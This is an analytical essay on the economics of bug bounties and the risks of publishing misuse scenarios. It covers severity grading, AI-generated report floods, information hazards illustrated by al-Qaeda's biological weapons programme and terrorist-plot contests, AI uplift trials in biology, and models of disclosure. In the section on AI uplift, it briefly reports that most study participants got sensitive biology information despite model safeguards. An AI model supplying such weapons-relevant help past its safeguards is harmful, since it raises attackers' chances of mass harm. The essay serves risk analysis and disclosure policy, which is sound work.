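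Two careful graders can disagree about a bug's severity because they can't tell from a crash whether an attacker could take control. Finding out may take weeks of work on an exploit. Researchers and vendors also have different interests, since a higher grade usually means more money for the researcher and more urgent work for the vendor.

The importance of a flaw also depends on how an organisation uses the product. Kara Sprague, chief executive of the bounty platform HackerOne, gives two examples in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). Several behaviours that look harmless may together let someone take over an account, and a refund process may work as programmed but still be open to abuse. A grader has to understand the purpose of the process to see the harm.

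Smaller projects often lack that expertise. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*, asked 90 open-source maintainers to rate features of bounty platforms. The maintainers rated help with calculating security scores among the most useful.

Google's main programme handles some of these difficulties by using three separate labels. The tier describes where the flaw is, with Tier 0 for places where an attack would have global impact. Severity describes the attack itself. High merit marks a report of exceptional quality. An attack on an unimportant website can therefore have a high severity but fall in a less important tier.

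### What severity of bugs programmes receive

Wang and colleagues published the change in each grade's share after the 2024 reward increase, in both percentage points and percent. Dividing the percentage-point change by the percent change gives the share before the increase. Atefi and colleagues counted valid reports by grade for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and for Firefox from 2012 to 2022.

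| Severity | Google, before July 2024 | Google, July–December 2024 | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | about 2% | about 2% | 2% | 26% |
| High | about 26% | about 30% | 50% | 42% |
| Medium | about 65% | about 58% | 32% | 21% |
| Low | about 2% | about 5% | 16% | 11% |
| No grade | about 4% | about 4% | left out | left out |

Rounding in the published figures could shift the larger Google shares by a few points. The browser figures include flaws that the vendors' own staff found. Those flaws make up more than half of all Chromium reports and about 70 percent of Firefox's, so the figures don't show what the bounties alone bought.

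Firefox's share of critical flaws is more than ten times Chromium's. The two browsers do much the same job, so their flaws are unlikely to differ that much in severity. Atefi and colleagues warn that the two programmes may define severity grades differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Comparing two vendors by their number of critical flaws could therefore be very misleading.

Low-severity flaws are also scarcer than one might expect, especially at Google, perhaps because programmes reject many minor reports outright. About half of the bugs in Google's main programme had no tier, which often meant the reporter received no money.

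### Why a report count says little about a programme

An invented example shows how much the severity mix matters. A programme receives 200 valid reports in a year, and the four grades of flaw are weighted 1, 10, 100 and 10,000 for the harm they would have caused.

| Severity | Reports | Weight | Averted harm | Share of reports | Share of averted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 | 1 | 150 | 75% | 1.3% |
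| Medium | 40 | 10 | 400 | 20% | 3.5% |
| High | 9 | 100 | 900 | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Critical | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 87.3% |
| Total | 200 | | 11,450 | 100% | 100% |

One critical report accounts for 87 percent of the averted harm, but losing it would hardly change the programme's report count. Another 150 low-severity reports would raise the count by 75 percent and the averted harm by about 1 percent. Although low-severity reports matter least, a manager who has to show a rising number of reports has an incentive to encourage them.

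The result depends on the weights, which nobody has measured. If the critical flaw has a weight of 1,000, its share of the harm falls to 41 percent. CVSS scores would not be better weights, because a flaw that scores 9.8 is not simply twice as harmful as one that scores 4.9. The example's severity mix is not unusual, however. With the same weights, critical flaws account for about 77 percent of the harm in Chromium's mix, 87 percent in Google's before the reward increase, and 98 percent in Firefox's.

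Counting only critical flaws is a problem because they are rare. If they arrive at random and average one a year, about 37 percent of years will have none, and the programme would look nearly worthless in those years even if nothing about it had changed. Comparing several years makes more sense, but a fall in the count could still mean that researchers have lost interest or that few serious flaws remain.

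Prizes don't have to match the harm either. They only have to make the search worth a researcher's time, and a skilled person may need just a few weeks to find a flaw that could do enormous damage. Google's highest reward is about 500 times its lowest, far less than the 10,000-fold range in the example.

#### Whether an attacker would have found it first

The example also assumes that every flaw would have caused harm if nobody had reported it. Atefi and colleagues argue that a report's value depends on the chance that an attacker would have found and used the flaw before someone harmless reported it. If *h* is the harm and *q* is that chance, the report is worth *q* × *h*. Suppose *q* is 10 percent for most flaws in the example but 1 percent for the critical one, because it is unusually obscure. The critical report then accounts for 41 percent of the expected benefit, the same share as if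 its weight had been 1,000.

A patch can reveal a flaw that attackers would never have noticed, so some reports could have no value or even do harm. Atefi and colleagues argue that this is true of many reports only if a second discovery is very unlikely. In the versions of each browser that ordinary people use, other people reporting to the vendor independently found about 9 percent of the reported flaws again, though their success is only a rough guide to what attackers can find.

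Known attacks were much rarer. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws that attackers had used among 25,358 Chromium reports, and 18 among 6,066 Firefox reports. These counts exclude undetected attacks and those that early reports prevented. They are also too small for firm conclusions, but attackers seemed to prefer severe flaws. About 71 percent of the exploited Chromium flaws were high-severity, compared with 45 percent of those that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5 percent of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26 percent of those that outsiders reported.

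A bug's severity does not always indicate how easy it is to find. In both browsers, people rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than medium-severity ones, perhaps because many low-severity flaws are easy to spot. They also rediscovered critical flaws often, which may be partly because larger prizes attract more people to look for them. Atefi and colleagues suggest that vendors base rewards on properties besides severity.

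They also found that outsiders and the vendors' own staff tended to report different kinds of flaws. That supports the case for bounties, because outsiders would add little if they found only what the staff were about to find.

### What Google got for higher prizes

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme by about 200 percent, and some smaller rewards by more. Wang and colleagues compared the six months after the increase with the 18 months before it. Their data covered 957 bugs from 487 researchers, excluding duplicates and bugs from special events and grants. For comparison they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two Google programmes whose published rewards had not changed, one for abuse of its services and one for its open-source software.

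The main programme rose from about 35 bugs a month to 48, or 37 percent. The comparison programmes rose by 11 percent, which could easily be chance. To test whether the rewards caused the larger rise, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. They estimated a jump of 13 bugs a month, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6, so the evidence for an effect on the total is suggestive at best.

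In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products to a separate programme with similar prizes, and the launch may have attracted attention of its own. In another check that left out cloud bugs, Wang and colleagues found that the total no longer rose, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained.

The table shows those large increases with their elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the average reward paid is associated with about 20 percent more bugs.

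| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | +900% | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | +278% | 2.16 (0.70–9.00) |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | about +56% | 0.26 (0.08–0.65) |

The Tier 0 result rests on few bugs, about six in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six months. The July table also divided applications into different columns, which may account for some of the shift between tiers. High-merit bugs rose too, and merit describes the quality of the report, so the new columns are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

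Severity changed much less. The share of bugs graded high or critical rose by only about four percentage points, which could be chance. Google seems to have bought more bugs in its most important products and better reports about them, but it is less clear that the attacks were more severe. This makes sense, because the largest reward increases were for bugs found in particular places. Tier 2, which covers normal applications, fell from roughly 29 percent of bugs to 14 percent, which suggests that researchers moved to better-paid targets.

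The higher prizes also raised the average payment from $1,507 to $4,175 per bug, and monthly spending from about $53,000 to $202,000. The extra spending comes to about $11,500 for each of the 13 extra bugs. If the three extra Tier 0 bugs a month were the only real gain, each cost about $50,000, half the top prize. That is probably still a good price for a flaw with global impact, provided Google's own staff would not have found it anyway, a question Wang and colleagues leave open.

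#### Veterans and newcomers

The increase could have brought Google more valuable bugs by redirecting existing researchers or by attracting new ones, and Wang and colleagues found signs of both. Veterans, who had reported to the programme before the increase, found fewer bugs in total afterwards. That decline was not unusual, since people leave or run out of ideas, but veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before.

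A small group of very productive people joined, although the number of newcomers did not clearly rise and most of them never found a valid bug. Measuring success by new sign-ups would not have shown this change.

Some of these people may have come from other companies' programmes, since Google was the only large vendor known to have raised its rewards during that period. If so, the elasticities would overstate the effect of every vendor raising its prizes together. The effect may also fade. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs in the main programme tapered off later in 2025, possibly because the easier ones had already been found. By then, AI tools and new rewards elsewhere had made it hard to isolate the effect of Google's prizes.

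### The cost of bad reports

Bounties attracted poor reports even before AI could write them. Maintainers told Ayala and colleagues in an early 2024 survey that their worst problems included the pressure to review reports and bounty hunters who cared more about money or a CVE entry than about security.

The number of reports then rose quickly. According to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, the bounty platform HackenProof says it received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the figure for the previous December. Its rival Immunefi received 136 percent more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. At Google, duplicate reports had risen fifteenfold since 2023, and the average report had become three times as long.

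These reports take up staff time even when the programme pays nothing for them. Suppose one submission in 20 is valid in the programme with 200 valid reports, and each submission takes half an hour to check. Checking all 4,000 submissions takes 2,000 hours, about one engineer's working year. If machine-written reports reduce the valid share to one in 100, the programme needs five engineers to avert the same harm.

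#### Programmes that stopped

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*). It had warned about invented bugs and low-impact reports in March (Keverenge 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google still accepted reports about its software supply chain, and its cloud programme could take some of the others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

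The developers of cURL had gone further in January and announced that they were ending their bounty on HackerOne. TechRadar lists cURL among the projects that AI-driven bounty spam overwhelmed. Intel also suspended a programme that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company did not confirm AI was the reason.

Ending a bounty removes one motive for sending bad reports, but it doesn't stop them all, since many of Anthropic's Glasswing reports to cURL were invalid too. It may also turn away the rare critical report if its finder won't send it without a reward.

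#### Prices, filters and fees

By early May 2026 Google had overhauled its Android and Chrome rewards to favour quality and real-world impact over volume, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the largest Android prize rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack on the phone's security chip that needs no user action and persists on the device. Standard Chrome payments fell. In a copy of the article on Fixed Intel, the base reward for Chrome memory errors is $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. Google now prefers a short report with proof of the bug to a long explanation, which AI can produce easily.

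Google still expected its total payments to rise in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. TechRadar reports that they had reached a record $17.1 million in 2025, shared among 747 researchers. At HackerOne, payments to researchers rose by 26 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Sprague told Help Net Security that routine medium-severity bugs would probably earn less, while those that need deeper investigation might hold their value or earn more. Her company sells bounty services, so she has an interest in saying that human researchers remain valuable, but the 2024 results are consistent with her prediction. Higher pay had only a weak effect on the total number of bugs, so a programme might lose few routine reports by paying less for them, although Wang and colleagues studied an increase in pay, not a cut.

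Platforms are also filtering submissions. Ng reports that HackerOne began checking researchers' identities in the third quarter of 2026 and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. HackenProof had automated the triage of 70 percent of its submissions by October. Even a small error rate could matter a great deal, because if an automated filter wrongly closed one of the 200 valid reports in the example, the programme might lose either 1 unit of averted harm or 10,000, depending on which report it was.

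Google is trying to improve the reports it receives by publishing good ones, which it hopes both people and AI agents will learn from. It will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the bug is fixed and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can propose edits and remain anonymous. This may help people who want to write better reports, but it gives spammers little reason to stop.

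A fee changes the incentive more directly. In October, Firedancer, a software project for the Solana cryptocurrency network, began requiring researchers to destroy one SOL, the network's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. If a report has a chance *p* of winning a prize *R*, and the fee is *f*, a researcher who cares only about money will submit it when *p* is greater than *f*/*R*. With a fee of $100, the report needs more than a 10 percent chance of winning if the prize is $1,000, but only more than a 0.1 percent chance if the prize is $100,000. A flat fee therefore filters out fewer weak reports when the prize is larger. Firedancer's researchers also lose the fee when a valid report is a duplicate. If the online store in Anand's case had charged a fee on the same terms, ten of the 11 people who reported the same real flaw would have lost it.

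## How publishing a misuse scenario can cause harm

A bounty programme can keep a report private until engineers have fixed the flaw, but a misuse scenario may never have a complete fix. Anyone thinking of publishing one therefore has to consider what a hostile reader could do with it. Publication may also help defenders, sometimes enough to justify the risk. The size of that risk depends on how the published scenario could lead to an attack.

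### From publication to attack

For a published scenario to cause an attack, a hostile person has to come across it, take an interest, make a plan, acquire the means and succeed. That person could learn of the scenario without seeing the original, from a news story or from a chatbot trained on the text.

Suppose *R* hostile people learn something new from the scenario. Let *i* be the share of them who take an interest, *p* the share of those who make a workable plan, *m* the share of the planners who acquire the means, and *s* the share of that last group who succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then

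*R* × *i* × *p* × *m* × *s*.

If *R* is 100 and the four shares are 10, 20, 5 and 10 percent, the answer is 0.01, or about a 1 percent chance of a single attack. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, so even a small chance matters for scenarios of mass harm. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good figures for a real scenario.

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one doubles the expected number of attacks, and doubling *p*, *m* and *s* together multiplies it by eight. If one term is close to zero, so is the result, even if the others are large. Much of the disagreement about publishing scenarios is about whether any term is that small. The formula overstates the harm if some of the attackers would otherwise have done something just as bad.

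### Ideas, details and attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by how the information is communicated. The table illustrates six of his types using the example of a child who wants biscuits, and adds the stage at which each type would help an attacker.

| Type | What creates the risk | Harmless illustration | Stage it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | A guest mentions that a chair makes a good ladder | Interest and planning |
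| Data hazard | Specific data, such as a design or a sequence | A guest says which shelf the tin is on | Planning and means |
| Attention hazard | Drawing notice to especially potent ideas or facts, even if they are already known | A parent announces, unprompted, that nobody may open the top cupboard | Interest |
| Template hazard | An example that other people can imitate | An older brother takes biscuits every day and gets away with it | Interest and planning |
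| Signalling hazard | Words or actions that reveal a hidden quality of the person behind them | A parent asks a neighbour for new hiding places, and the child realises the old ones were the only ones | Interest and planning |
| Evocation hazard | A vivid way of presenting something | A guest describes how the biscuits smelled as they came out of the oven | Interest |

Attention hazards are the least intuitive, because the attacker learns nothing that was secret. Bostrom explains them as a search problem, in which an attacker has to work out which of countless ways to do harm are worth trying. Experts who publish a short list of their own side's worst weaknesses do much of that search for him, and the better their analysis, the more it helps. "Already public" is therefore a weaker defence for publicising a scenario than it sounds, because an obscure paper and a front-page story with the same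 facts have different effects on *R* and *i*.

An idea can also be dangerous without any details if the reader can work them out. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible, because a capable group then knows that its effort would not be wasted.

Signalling hazards can also do harm without helping an attacker. In one of Bostrom's examples, a topic attracts so many cranks that serious academics avoid it to protect their reputations. If that happened to research on misuse scenarios, the work would fall to people with less expertise and perhaps less caution.

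Secrecy is also risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. This is a reason to decide what to disclose before publication, because withdrawing a scenario afterwards may attract more attention than leaving it published.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not estimate how common or serious they are. Such an estimate would require evidence about what hostile people have read and done, and there is very little of it.

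### How al-Qaeda noticed biological weapons

The main evidence for attention hazards is a 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons, and wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He had noticed the enemy's constant worry that anyone could make such weapons from ordinary materials. The following month, he and Atif started a weapons programme.

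The warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind may have included one from William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how little of a biological agent an attacker would need. Al-Zawahiri does not seem to have learned any technique from such warnings, but they gave him a reason to start reading, which is almost exactly what Bostrom means by an attention hazard. The book then led him to scientific journals and other books.

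Still, this is one document, from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul. The seller said the computer had been stolen from Atif's office. Al-Zawahiri was recommending a project to a colleague, so he may have exaggerated how new it was. Al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty. The warnings may have directed al-Qaeda's interest towards biology, but they can't have created its interest in weapons of mass destruction.

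George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. If he was right, the cause was closer to a template hazard, and American officials could have done little to prevent it by choosing their words more carefully. Both accounts could be partly true.

The programme was small, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, but al-Qaeda was bad at finding one. The first scientist failed to obtain what he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory after the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in October 2001. Nothing in Pita and Gunaratna's account suggests that the group ever had a usable weapon, although a US commission concluded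 in 2005 that the programme was further ahead than intelligence agencies had first estimated.

In terms of the formula, the warnings probably raised *i*, and the programme then failed mainly at *m*. The warnings arguably did some good, because al-Zawahiri believed their claim that biological weapons were simple to make and spent time and money on a project that was beyond his organisation. But that would be a poor reason to repeat them, because a group that has become interested can try again with better staff, and a single success would outweigh many failures.

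### Two contests for terrorist plots

Two American writers tested the opposite view by asking the public for terrorist plots. One was Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had long complained that governments planned around "movie-plot threats", dramatic and very specific attacks that were unlikely to happen. In April 2006 he invited readers of his blog to submit the most unlikely but still plausible plot for 20 to 30 unskilled attackers with about $500,000. Schneier (2006) reports in *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* that he had received 782 comments by the end of the month.

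Some people emailed Schneier to accuse him of giving terrorists ideas. Others said that their own ideas were too terrifying to post, and a few would not even tell him. Schneier answered that both groups wrongly assumed that attacks are easy and that terrorists lack only good ideas. He said that ideas were "a dime a dozen" and that "the hard part is execution", because attackers have to find willing recruits, coordinate them and avoid mistakes. Some of the plots needed very little skill or equipment, yet he knew of no terrorist attack in the United States since September 2001, so a shortage of ideas could hardly explain the lack of attacks.

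The economist Steven Levitt asked much the same question on 8 August 2007, the day after his *Freakonomics* blog moved to the *New York Times* website. He suggested that posting ideas could be a public service, because far more of his readers opposed terrorism than took part in it. TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror* reported just under 600 comments by the next afternoon. Many were earnest suggestions for plots, and others were attacks on Levitt. In Freakonomics' *Terrorism, Part II*, he wrote that his correspondents could not decide whether he was "a moron, a traitor, or both". He replied that terrorists presumably spend their time thinking up plots, and that they already have a virtually infinite number of simple ones to choose from.

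Schneier (2007), in *New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest*, distinguished between holding such a contest on his own blog and holding it on the newspaper's website, but did not explain the difference. A national newspaper reaches more people, and therefore probably more hostile ones. If one reader in 100,000 is hostile, a million readers include about ten hostile ones, so publishing to a large audience can be risky even if most readers are harmless, as Levitt points out.

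#### What the contests leave open

In terms of the formula, Schneier and Levitt claimed that *R* is small because hostile people already have plenty of ideas. Schneier added that *m* and *s* are small because attacks are hard. Al-Qaeda's experience supports his view that attacks are hard, as does that of Aum Shinrikyo, which had ample money and technical resources but obtained only a harmless strain when it tried to make a biological weapon.

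The first point is harder to establish. The contest shows that ordinary ideas are plentiful, but it is much weaker evidence about unusual ones, because the people who thought they had the worst ideas kept them out. In *Should you give ideas to terrorists?*, a post about the contest on a Stanford law blog, Greenberg asked whether anyone can assume that attackers will eventually think of every creative plan. He pointed out that the patent system rests partly on the premise that some people invent things that others would not. He also wondered whether it was arrogant to think one's own idea was that special. Most of the ideas in the 782 comments probably were not that special.

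A software company can at least count how often a second person reports the same flaw. The entries in Schneier's contest fell into a few broad categories, such as attacks on infrastructure, but that is weak evidence of how often two people had the same plot. Some hostile readers are also less inventive than people who enter contests. An idea that seems obvious to a security expert may be new to someone who has never thought about the subject.

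Even if ideas are plentiful, good ones may be hard to pick out. An attacker who reads 782 unsorted comments still has to do most of the searching himself, and a judge who knows the subject shortens that search by announcing the best entry. Schneier did choose a winner, though he said he almost didn't want to because the long list was the real point.

A more serious objection is that ideas and execution are not separate. Lead and Gold's *Open source training tips for terrorists* (2007) quotes the critic Gabriel Schoenfeld on Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit struggling at a flight school in Minnesota. Schoenfeld thought that Moussaoui might have needed "only scant prompting" to find an easier way to attack. This is speculation about one man, but the general point is sound. A good plan for someone with few skills avoids the step he cannot manage. Schneier's reply therefore works well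 for an obvious plan that is hard to carry out, but badly for a new plan that is attractive because it is easy. New, easy plans may be rare, but they are the ones that worry a person deciding whether to publish.

### Whether AI makes execution easier

When Schneier held his contest, an attacker who lacked a skill had to learn it or find somebody who already had it. AI may now be able to provide some of that help. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much a tool or piece of information increases a person's chance of causing harm. They usually estimate it by giving people a related task and comparing those who have AI with those who have only the internet. Much of the published work is about biology.

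The early results were reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review published in September, reports that OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild gain, which could have been due to chance. The think tank RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people drew up with and without a language model. Later studies used stronger models and found a large gap between work on a computer and work in a laboratory.

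#### Work on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions from eight sets of tests. Some had up to 13 hours for a task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

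AI models working alone often did even better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models to their full potential. About 90 percent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

These results suggest that AI can help a novice with the knowledge needed for planning. They don't show that a novice could make a workable plan, because answering expert questions correctly is a different task, or carry one out, because nobody in the study did laboratory work. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

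#### Work in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the best test of physical work so far, a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and set them tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

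The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

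The small difference in favour of the group without AI could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much worse than expected. They rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone work than by reading instructions. People with AI lost some faith in it between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

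This supports Schneier's view that execution is hard, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few participants succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these participants and models.

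The laboratory conditions also differed from those of a real attack, making the work easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. But they had only eight weeks and no one to help them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

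Chan and colleagues also describe a dispute about how much these physical barriers matter. According to a later analysis, researchers overstate the need for tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to put into words. AI systems have also planned and run some experiments with laboratory robots, which could reduce the handwork a person has to do. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift is real but, for now, mainly affects digital tasks.

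#### More capable models and attackers

The models in both 2026 studies date from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, describes tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

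In September, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and explained the two thresholds more plainly. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could. The higher threshold requires a model to replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that.

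Al-Qaeda's programme had trouble finding even ordinary specialists, so a model that could do part of their work would have removed one of its main obstacles. The model would not have supplied the materials or a safe place to work. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish people acting alone, who mainly gain information and advice, from organised groups, which can combine that help with their members' skills and facilities. Hong's novices were closer to people acting alone, while Anthropic's warning in June was about organised groups, so the trial and the warning do not contradict each other.

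Anthropic is judging its own product, and its conclusions apply to a model without its safeguards. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has extra filters for biology, and only a few trusted partners can use the model without them. The tests behind such judgments also become outdated quickly. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports that the newest automated test its reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May.

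Trials with people are slower and more expensive than automated tests, and companies have published few of them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers, of which only Anthropic had such a trial. The trial's groups had eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan.

#### What this means for Schneier's answer

The evidence on biology mostly supports Schneier's answer for a novice working alone in a laboratory, at least with the models of 2025. It is much less reassuring about a capable group with newer models. His answer is weakest for attacks carried out entirely on computers, where there may be no laboratory work to slow the attacker down. Anand's 30-minute exploit is one example, though he was an expert.

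AI could also strengthen the other half of his argument. An attacker who can get a hundred plots from a chatbot gains little from one more on a blog, unless an expert has vouched for it. Publishing a mediocre scenario would then matter less than it did in 2006, but a very good one could matter more because more readers would be able to act on it.

As a very rough illustration, suppose AI multiplied *p* by four and *m* by 1.4, in line with the central estimates from the two studies. The expected number of attacks in the earlier example would rise from 0.01 to 0.056, even though most attackers would still fail. The studies measured success at tasks, not attacks, so the real multipliers could be very different.

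AI capabilities are likely to grow, and a published scenario stays public while they do. A plan that nobody could carry out in 2026 may be feasible with the models of 2028. Someone who publishes a plan because it is hard to carry out is assuming it will stay hard for as long as people can find the text.

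## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

A published scenario also reaches people who could block the attack. If enough of them act on it, publication can reduce the danger even though some hostile readers learn something. The result depends largely on what defenders can do with the information, which varies widely between software, AI models and biology.

### Swire's model

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system becomes safer when outsiders can inspect it and point out its faults. Military and intelligence experts tend to prefer the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each group may be right about its own field. He asked how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

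| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: facts that everyone can already look up | Open source: the code of a widely used program |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the location of land mines | Information sharing: details of a new attack that companies pass to each other |

A serious misuse scenario will often belong with information sharing, the awkward case in which both sides have much to learn.

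An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves on a path to explain why openness suits computer security. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who sees it happen will avoid the pit and can warn others. A hidden defence therefore works best when an attacker gets one attempt, learns little from it and cannot share what he learned. Hackers can easily probe a program thousands of times, and one who finds a way in can post it online. Secrecy also hinders defenders, because Microsoft could hardly tell millions of customers to fix a flaw without hostile people hearing about it.

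Surveillance is an exception because a burglar can walk past a concealed camera many times without learning anything about it. By the same reasoning, an AI company might publish a flaw in its model's refusals but not disclose how it monitors for misuse.

Security professionals challenged parts of the model. Aitel (2004) argued in a mailing list exchange, *Re: Security & Obscurity*, that attackers never run out of attempts, because they can run a program as often as they like. Swire replied that attackers may not be able to do this when the program runs on somebody else's system. The same distinction now applies between AI models that run on a developer's servers and those that anyone can download.

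Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that estimating how much attackers learn was harder than Swire allowed. A defender who underestimates this will expect attackers to need weeks for something they can do much sooner. Swire agreed that the estimate was often difficult. His interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads slowly, and that many attackers follow a script they don't understand and give up when one step fails.

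There is some evidence that publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws that had limited disclosure. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of their potential targets, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. The two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways, but the result makes it hard to argue that attackers already know everything, even in software security, where the case for openness is strongest.

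### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break Swire's two questions into a longer list and apply it to AI research. They consider only deliberate misuse and only the effect of publication on security. Research has other benefits, so they accept that publishing may be right even when it makes misuse somewhat more likely.

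#### What attackers gain

Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers might discover it themselves, as happens with software flaws, or hear about it from each other.

Researchers often add that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten laboratories each publish because one of the other nine might, the knowledge comes out sooner than if all ten had waited. Their rule makes sense as a policy for the field, but it is less helpful to a finder who knows that a newspaper will print the scenario tomorrow.

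Attackers, too, can use a publication only if they notice it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires, which can range from nothing to a large laboratory. Knowledge meant for defence can also help them. For example, the design of a system that detects attacks may show an attacker how to avoid it.

The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A deep scientific insight mainly helps very capable groups that had narrowly missed it, while working code helps people who could not have written their own. A finished AI model helps those who could not afford to train one. Leaving out the code therefore protects against weaker attackers but does little to stop the strongest.

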